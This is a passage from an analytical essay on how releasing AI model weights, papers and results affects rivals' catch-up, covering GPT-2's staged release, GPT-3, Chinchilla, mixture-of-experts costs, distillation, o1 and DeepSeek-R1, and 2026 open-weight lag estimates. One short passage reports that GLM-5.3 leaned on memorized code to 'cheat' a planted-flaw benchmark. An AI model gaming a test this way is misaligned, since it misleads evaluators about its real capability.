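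This suggests, with important exceptions, that a developer worried about frontier rivals should be more careful with news of a successful large model, while one worried about wide use should be more careful with the weights of a small model. OpenAI used size to limit use when it released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first.

Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher, but the paper about it was valuable to frontier developers because it showed that they were using their compute inefficiently. In the example above, a developer that switched from GPT-3's combination of model size and training data to the most efficient one would need about 40 percent less training compute. DeepMind didn't release Chinchilla's weights, so developers learned this from the paper alone. Meta's experiments with small models were also informative. Under the Chinchilla paper's recommendations, a 10-billion-parameter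 model would be trained on 200 billion tokens, but Meta found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

A small model can also reveal the value of a new training method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On this scale, OpenAI's o1-mini, which learned to reason at length before answering, scored 2.16, while GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced months later as its largest chat model, scored 2.09. The gap is small, and a single number can't capture everything a model does. But if training in reasoning can make a smaller model match a much larger one, knowing this may be more useful to a frontier rival than further evidence that size helps.

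Size is also a weaker guide to how much computation a model needs to run when the model reasons at length. Generating an answer takes about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a 13-billion-parameter model that writes 14 times as many tokens as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 uses slightly more computation per answer. The small model is still easier to store, but running it for thousands of users will take a lot of chips.

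Size also matters less when a developer sells access to a model through an API, because it then affects customers only through the price.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, a small part of the network called a router sends each token to a few of many "experts", which are blocks of parameters. Training and running costs therefore depend mostly on the number of active parameters (those used for each token), but storage depends on the total number of parameters.

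The table compares Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, with the K2 Team's dense 32B model.

| | K2 Team's 32B model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 34.8 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Training operations per trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token when running | 64 billion | 208 billion |
| File at 16 bits | 70 GB | 5,600 GB |

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less arithmetic per token. A dense model with as many parameters would need 27 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3. The difficulty in running Kimi K3 is memory, because its weights would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each at 16 bits per parameter, or 18 chips at 4 bits. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, so the model needs more chips than this in practice.

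The amount of memory a large model needs affects who can use its weights. A hosting company can load the model once and serve thousands of customers from the same chips, so the memory costs little per customer. A person running the model for a single project would have to pay for all the memory and leave most of it idle. Large open-weight models are therefore likely to spread mainly through hosting companies. This still gives most users what they want, but researchers who need to change the weights themselves, or who can't send their data to another company, still need access to a large cluster.

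The 32B model is nearly the reverse case, because few groups could afford to replicate it but a great many can run it. Training it on 22 trillion tokens took about 14 times as much compute as training GPT-3, but the file is a fifth of the size and just fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. The team trained it on nearly 700 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3 and 77 for LLaMA-13B. Releasing the weights saves users much more compute when the developer has trained a small model on this much data, because rebuilding it would take far more compute than running it.

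In 2022, it was less clear that mixture-of-experts models were worth building. Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence that the advantage of these models shrank as they grew, but noted that the experiments had used a fixed amount of data and might have underestimated the benefit. Developers have since built much larger mixture-of-experts models, and Kimi K3's results show that the design works near the frontier.

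### Why size is a temporary barrier

Training a model to a fixed level of quality gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy about every nine months.

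Hardware improvements halve the cost every 24 months and algorithmic improvements halve it every nine, so together they halve it about every six and a half months (1/24 + 1/9 ≈ 0.15 halvings per month). A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, or about 22 months.

Two examples in the same paper are close to this estimate. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, about a tenfold reduction every 21 months. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a reason to advertise a low figure. According to the scaling formula, developers could also get some of that saving just by choosing a better balance of model size and training data.

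The rate for language models today is less certain. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate improvements in algorithms, and their figures were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The rate also depends on what researchers count. It is much higher if better training data and distillation count as algorithmic progress than if only changes to the network and the training procedure do. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a tenfold reduction takes 25 months. At tenfold a year it takes 12 months, and at thirtyfold about 8. An estimate of how soon a rival could copy a particular model should include everything the rival can use, including distillation.

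Without the weights, a group that can't afford to replicate a model now has to wait until the cost falls far enough. In a hypothetical case, a model costs $50 million to train and a university laboratory can spend $500,000. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, which takes about 44 months at the rate of tenfold every 22 months. If the developer releases the weights today, the laboratory gets the capability up to 44 months sooner, depending on whether someone else would have released a similar model in the meantime.

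Falling costs don't bring the laboratory closer to the frontier. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which everyone gets better performance for the same money. Large developers benefit from the performance effect too, and they have increased their spending. The compute used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010, much faster than hardware got cheaper. A small group may afford last year's frontier model just as the leaders move on to a more expensive one.

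How fast costs fall also depends partly on what developers publish. Hardware suppliers sell to everyone, but a laboratory can keep a better training method to itself. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders may widen their advantage this way. If frontier developers had kept results like Chinchilla private, costs for everyone else would have fallen more slowly. A paper on efficiency can therefore speed up many groups, including those with no interest in the model it describes.

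Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a large model's output, makes the large model's abilities cheaper to use. The GPT-3 paper suggested it on the grounds that the model was expensive and inconvenient to run and that most tasks would need only a few of its skills. At the time, nobody had tried it with models of hundreds of billions of parameters. Distillation takes little compute. If a teacher the size of GPT-3 writes a billion tokens of examples and a 13-billion-parameter student trains on them once, the two steps together take about 0.14 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. A rival still needs a pretrained student, but since LLaMA's release it has usually been able to download one.

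Small models have caught up with older large ones fairly quickly. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 1.60, and GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI released 16 months later, scored 1.66. The difference equals only about a month of progress at the frontier, so the two are best treated as equally capable. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. Because OpenAI made both, the comparison shows how fast the cost of running a capability can fall, but not how fast a rival could have achieved the same.

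Some abilities are harder to fit into a small model. Meta trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on the same amount of data, so the differences between them mostly reflect size. The larger one scored 0.3 points higher on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but 6.6 points higher on TriviaQA, where it had to answer factual questions without looking anything up. A small copy may therefore adequately replace the original on tasks that need little stored knowledge, or where it can search for what it needs, years before it can recall facts as well as the original.

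## What did withholding GPT-2 and publishing GPT-3 do to other developers?

OpenAI published papers on both GPT-2 and GPT-3 but at first withheld the full-sized weights. Six months after the GPT-2 announcement, two students put an equivalent model online for anyone to download. After GPT-3, comparable weights weren't available to outsiders for about two years, although DeepMind had trained a better model within seven months. These are the best-documented cases of their kind, partly because people who worked on the models and the copies later gave interviews about them.

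### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model could continue a few sentences of text far more coherently than earlier models. For example, it turned a short prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story that included a biologist from La Paz. OpenAI published the smallest of the model's four versions, some of the code and a paper. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and most of the training code.

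OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because the model could be misused. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. It doesn't mention a wish to slow down other developers.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that employees had other motives too. A senior OpenAI employee told him that the company wanted to set an example, so that researchers would be used to withholding models by the time it mattered more. The employee also said that a Google blog post in January 2019 had influenced the decision. Google's researchers had mentioned writing long, realistic articles as a possible use of their new network design, and OpenAI wanted to speak first. So OpenAI already believed that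 at least one rival was close behind. If it was right, Google would soon have had a similar model without the GPT-2 paper's help.

OpenAI released the other versions over the next nine months, while other developers built similar models.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What other developers did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released small versions of a similar model, Grover, with its training code |
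| June | 355 million | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy but then decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model; two Brown University students released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
| September | 774 million | Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters; Grover's developers released their largest version |
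| November | 1.5 billion | |

### Who copied GPT-2

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. There may have been more, since OpenAI found it hard to know whom to contact at other organizations, and the conversations involved proprietary systems. OpenAI didn't say how good the copies were. At that point, nobody had released a full-sized version to the public.

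Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown students, released theirs on August 22. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, said that the pair had no earlier experience with language models. They worked as follows:

1. They took Grover's published code, changed it to train the model in the same way as GPT-2, and kept nearly all of Grover's hyperparameters.
2. They rebuilt the training data from the brief description in OpenAI's paper. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates, pages in other languages, Wikipedia articles and very short texts.
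3. They trained the model on Google's cloud service. A single run cost about $50,000 at the usual prices.

The copy had a similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to the original GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets. Shevlane describes its results as generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2's but better than the second largest's. The project used about $500,000 worth of computing, far more than one run would need, because the students trained ten models with different settings and data. The first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a single model for under $10,000.

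Leahy, who later helped lead EleutherAI, had less success. He spent about 200 hours on his copy and said OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need", but his model was much worse than the full-sized GPT-2. Grover's lead developer thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little data. His failure makes the students' claim that an "overwhelming number" of people could replicate GPT-2 look somewhat exaggerated, though a second attempt would probably have gone better.

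Google gave both projects free use of its chips, and it also helped the teams behind Grover and CTRL. Leahy had almost given up, because his chips didn't have enough memory, when Google offered him a much larger cluster. Gokaslan believed that Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips, which were then the easiest to use for training such a model. He also said that Google asked the students to release their model quietly. Google's help made replication quicker than the students' own budgets would have allowed, and this had little to do with what OpenAI chose to publish.

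Nvidia's August model had more than five times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. Nvidia published the code as Megatron-LM but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee said Nvidia did this to avoid bad publicity. A company able to train this model had little need for the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, so OpenAI's decision to withhold them probably didn't slow Nvidia down.

### The developers who held back

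Several developers followed OpenAI's example, though not always because they agreed with it. Hugging Face, then a small company working on chatbots, trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that releasing a larger model first would have been unfair, since Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that the company expected OpenAI to release the full model soon anyway. AI21 Labs thought OpenAI had overestimated the risk of fake news, but released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model out of respect for OpenAI's researchers.

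Grover's developers held back their largest version in May, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead developer vetted them mainly by searching for their names on Google. The developers also published the training code that the Brown students later used, so holding back one set of weights did little to prevent replication.

Larger companies also withheld models. Facebook researchers working with Harvard didn't release a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, and Microsoft withheld those of the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Shevlane thinks they did so because of the risks. OpenAI's announcement may well have encouraged this, since it had made journalists more interested in the dangers of such models, but some of these companies might have withheld their models for commercial reasons anyway.

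One release was enough to end this restraint. Leahy nearly released his model, and a call with OpenAI's policy director didn't fully persuade him to withhold it. He changed his mind only after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the release would set a bad precedent. Nobody had a similar conversation with the Brown students, who had emailed technical questions to the researchers who wrote the GPT-2 paper but got no reply.

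### What the delay bought

OpenAI's schedule lasted nearly nine months, but the weights of an equivalent model were available after six months. Shevlane estimates that the schedule delayed malicious users by four to seven months. The low end presumably reflects the lax control over Grover's largest model, and the high end reflects the release of CTRL. By November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its plan so that other developers could learn from a complete example of a staged release.

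The last part of the delay made little difference to most users, at least for producing convincing text. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the second-largest version, which had 774 million parameters and was available in August, and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

OpenAI used the delay to look for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums, though less by mid-May, and saw no sign that they were writing code for it. They couldn't observe governments or skilled criminal groups. The delay may therefore have prevented some misuse, but no one can say how much. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and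 let society adapt.

Other researchers were divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on detecting machine-written text more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that a staged release wasn't useful in this case because the model was too easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Some researchers still recommended staged release years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

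Withholding GPT-2 may have helped some developers. Leahy said that OpenAI's secrecy made him want to copy the model, because it was "much cooler to do something scary". The Brown students wanted to show how easy replication was. If OpenAI had released everything in February, they would all have had much less reason to build copies, and the Brown students would have had less reason to publish OpenWebText, their substitute for OpenAI's dataset. By the autumn, other developers could download usable replacements for the data and training code that OpenAI had withheld. But OpenAI could have released both much sooner, so this only partly offsets the delay.

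### How OpenAI published GPT-3

OpenAI tried to attract less attention with GPT-3. The senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI delayed the paper and then deliberately released "just a really big, dull paper". It contained many graphs and a long discussion of the model's weaknesses, but gave little prominence to text the model had written. OpenAI didn't publish a blog post. The employee linked these choices to concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

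The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. In June, OpenAI began letting selected customers use the model through an API, which undid much of the effort to avoid publicity. Early users posted examples of the model writing working software, and Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked in the week of July 19–25, nearly two months after the paper. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from July 12 to 22. The number mentioning GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The API therefore gave GPT-3 much more publicity than the paper did.

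Other developers produced comparable models over the next two years.

| Date | Model | Developer | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | A paper, then use through an API from June |
| December 2020 | Gopher | DeepMind | Nothing until a paper in December 2021 |
| From May 2021 | HyperCLOVA, Megatron-Turing NLG and others | Naver of South Korea; Microsoft and Nvidia | Papers, and in some cases use through an API |
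| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Weights, but of a model one-ninth the size of GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Weights, for researchers whom Meta approved |
| By July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | Weights, for anyone |

The lag between published papers can be misleading. Judging by publication dates, DeepMind took 19 months to surpass GPT-3 with Gopher, but it actually took seven.

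Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 survey of GPT-3's successors for Rethink Priorities, reports that OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2 percent lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3 (90 percent interval: $5–33 million). Much of the difference came from better chips, which Meta would have benefited from even if OpenAI had never published anything. Meta could also use methods and software that other developers had published since 2020.

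EleutherAI had the GPT-3 paper from the start but lacked the hardware to train a model of that size. Google couldn't lend it enough chips, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. CoreWeave then offered to buy chips for it, but a worldwide shortage delayed delivery. In Leahy's view, the engineering was also much harder than for GPT-2.

### Did GPT-3 speed up Google and DeepMind?

GPT-3 was well ahead of the trend in model size. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, Nvidia's model had 8.3 billion that August, and Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, about an elevenfold increase in a year. If growth had continued at that rate, the first model with 175 billion parameters would have appeared around the end of January 2021, eight months after the GPT-3 paper. This is a crude guess based on three models, and GPT-2 may have encouraged developers to build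 the other two. It also can't show how much sooner any particular rival built a model of that size because of GPT-3.

Cottier estimated the effect more directly by considering what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the earlier scaling laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which showed that models improve predictably as they get larger. He thought another developer would have discovered the scaling laws, or built a model with GPT-3's capabilities, about six months later, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. He gave the same estimate and interval for how much GPT-3's release sped up Google and DeepMind.

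These two estimates agree only if the main thing Google and DeepMind lacked was the idea. If DeepMind had become convinced of the value of scaling six months later and then worked at the same pace, it would have finished Gopher in June 2021 instead of December 2020. The ends of Cottier's interval correspond to January 2021 and June 2022, so under his estimate, the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

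Cottier's main argument is that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but hadn't realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how reliably models would improve with size. After seeing GPT-3, DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Leahy similarly recalled that most researchers had considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" before GPT-3. If Leahy and Cottier are right, learning that scaling worked helped these companies more than code or data would have.

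The effect seems to have been smaller, at least on DeepMind. Irving recalled that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out. DeepMind also finished Gopher, a model 1.6 times as large as GPT-3, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, which would have been hard if it had started only after that paper came out. Most plausibly, GPT-3 gave an existing project more support inside the company and perhaps a larger budget. This could still have saved several months, but a speed-up of more than a year seems unlikely. Google finished PaLM later, so GPT-3 had more time to influence it.

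Cottier's estimate is best treated as an informed guess. He spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted some 30 experts, but he warns that many of his numbers are highly uncertain and that he generalized from a few similar cases. He saw little sign of multiple discovery, in which laboratories reach the same result independently, among the models he studied. This is hard to test because a laboratory close to the same result had no reason to announce it once OpenAI had published.

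### Publicity and inside knowledge

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most accelerated similar models, ahead of free or subsidized computing and published training software. Publicity can reach executives who control budgets but don't read technical papers. Publicity is an especially plausible cause of the models that appeared from May 2021, ten months or more after public interest peaked. Interest also spread well beyond the United States. In 2020, China had the highest share of Google searches for GPT-3 of any country, although few people there use Google and those who do may not be typical.

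Publicity is a less convincing explanation for Gopher, because DeepMind finished it only five months after the publicity peaked in July. DeepMind's researchers would have read OpenAI's scaling-law and GPT-3 papers as soon as they came out, and Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. His move, the two papers and the July publicity all fell within ten months, and the available evidence can't separate their effects.

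If rivals mainly respond to publicity, a developer can avoid speeding them up as much by publishing quietly and avoiding impressive demonstrations. If rivals' researchers learn enough from the paper, a quiet release makes little difference, and the developer would have to delay the paper. Neither step would help much if rivals get the important knowledge by hiring the developer's employees.

### Delayed papers

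OpenAI delayed its paper on GPT-3, and DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher. Cottier estimates the delays at four months and nine months, counting from when each paper could have been ready. He believes both companies waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model. He also believes both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, though he didn't estimate by how much.

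The GPT-3 delay probably mattered more to frontier developers. If the paper had come out four months earlier, DeepMind and Google could have started their own projects up to four months sooner. The gain might have been smaller, because Kaplan and colleagues had already published the scaling laws in January 2020. An earlier Gopher paper would have shown that DeepMind had caught up and that larger models kept improving, but it would have been less surprising than GPT-3 because other developers already knew such a model was possible by the time Gopher was ready.

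Waiting was hard on OpenAI's staff because they would have lost much of the recognition for their work if another group had published a similar model during those months. The senior employee remembered constant pressure and said it was "really costly if someone releases their paper" first. He also thought that a delay of a few months "doesn't really count". Cottier suspected that OpenAI may have published sooner than it needed to in order to beat its rivals, but he didn't have enough evidence to be confident. If his central estimate is right, OpenAI could probably have waited a few more months and still been first, but its staff had no way of knowing that.

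### Withholding the weights but publishing the result

Withholding weights mainly slows down people who can't train a model themselves, and the length of the delay depends on how much the model costs to copy. A copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train, little enough for a sponsor to give to students. Meta's final run for OPT-175B cost about 34 times as much, despite using chips two years newer. Costs then fell, and by May 2024 a developer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

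Frontier developers could learn from the paper alone that GPT-3 worked, so publishing a result while withholding the weights slows the developers with the most resources the least. This may be sensible for a developer worried about misuse by the public, as OpenAI was with GPT-2, but it helps much less if the developer is worried about a race among leading laboratories.

Other companies were also partly responsible for the two-year wait for comparable weights. DeepMind, Naver, Microsoft and Nvidia all had models similar to GPT-3 before Meta released OPT-175B, and any of them could have ended the wait by publishing its weights. One OpenAI employee had expected the high cost of computing to protect GPT-3 for "a year, at best". That protection lasted longer partly because these companies also kept their weights private. Some had a commercial reason to do so, since OpenAI had shown that developers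 could sell access to a large language model through an API.

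## How fast do rivals catch up now, and how much of that is due to releases?

Outsiders waited about two years after GPT-3 for the weights of a comparable model. In 2026, open-weight models matched the leading closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) after roughly two to seven months, depending on the test. Releases probably explain part of this speed, and developers independently making the same discoveries may explain some of the rest.

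### Current lags

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates the lag in three steps:

1. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It finds the latest date on which the best model in existence wasn't clearly better than this one.
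3. It counts the days since that date, then averages the counts over the whole period.

Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores to decide whether one model is clearly better. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is generous, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate must be higher than the closed model's.

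The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Comparing two models within the same samples removes some, but not all, of this uncertainty.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber capabilities for two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In a long attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI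 had measured lags of six to ten months.

Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes newer figures from a September test in which models judged photos of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The most recent estimates, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), use an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights came out to the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

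| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |
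| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, released in December | 175 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's average of four months is slightly longer than the three months it found for 2023 to 2025. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed, but Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. Some of the differences come from how the lag is measured. Raschka measures it only up to the day of release, while Epoch AI's daily average includes the months before an open-weight model has a successor. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had grown from 64 days to 93 by December 3.

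### Why the estimates differ

The lag depends heavily on the test. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same model only matched GPT-4, which was then more than a year old.

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run WeirdML, estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. However, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly degraded version and make the models look worse than they are.

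Memorized code can also inflate scores. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also use memorized code, so it isn't clear how much this changes the lag.

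A model can catch up in one area and remain well behind in another. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with Kimi K3's strong benchmark results ten weeks later. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its US counterpart tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks and found it far behind the leading US models. K3's release therefore doesn't show that Amodei was wrong.

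All of these methods also miss models that a developer has finished but not announced, as was true of Gopher for a year.

### What o1 revealed by existing

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are an unusually good example of two kinds of disclosure. OpenAI showed that they worked when it released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and four months later another company explained how to build them.

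OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), gave test scores and a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It said that OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. A graph showed that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI withheld the details of the training method, the data and the model's size. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

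Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it used and that spending more on it was worthwhile. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later, on November 20. Alibaba released the weights of one, QwQ-32B-Preview, later that month, and Google followed in December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All three models came out before DeepSeek published its R1 paper on January 20, 2025, so Alibaba and Google did not have that paper to work from.

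Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes this as a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put effort into a problem once they know someone has solved it. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information by then.

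DeepSeek already had an important part of the method before o1, however. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, called GRPO, in February 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

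Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rare successes on hard questions therefore have a large effect on the model.

DeepSeek later said the additional training that turned its base model into R1 cost $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model. DeepSeek could have afforded this training much earlier, so it may have needed o1 to show that the training was worth trying at scale. But researchers tend to get around to cheap experiments, so DeepSeek might have made the discovery soon without o1. It seems plausible that o1 saved DeepSeek several months, but the dates alone can't rule out a much smaller saving.

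### What R1 gave other developers

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a license that let anyone use them and train other models on R1's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, below o1's 75.7 percent.

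The paper also gave the recipe. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the team proceeded as follows:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning.
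2. It used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned the base model on these and other examples, about 800,000 in total.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time with general requests as well.

DeepSeek also reported that it had tried two techniques without success: rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and using a search method similar to the one in game-playing programs. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on techniques like these, so the negative results could save another laboratory weeks of experiments. However, they showed only that DeepSeek couldn't make the techniques work.

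DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 examples and released their weights. The table compares three of these with R1 and with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
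| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, the 7B model distilled from R1 beat the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. So a group with a small model and a modest budget gained much more from R1's written reasoning than from its training recipe. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens.

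Developers could train small reasoning models on output from models other than R1. On January 10, ten days before R1's release, a team at the University of California, Berkeley published Sky-T1, a 32B Qwen model fine-tuned on 17,000 examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The training cost less than $450, and the model scored 43.3 percent on AIME. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 percent, but it learned from far more examples. Sky-T1 is a rare case in which we can see roughly what outsiders could do without R1's release. They would have had small reasoning models anyway, though probably weaker ones for some months.

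Other developers built on R1 quickly. Three weeks after its release, Hugging Face's Open-R1 project published 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1, and a 7B model trained on them performed about as well as DeepSeek's own. Around the same time, another Berkeley group trained the distilled 1.5B model further with reinforcement learning for about $4,500 and reported 43.1 percent on AIME.

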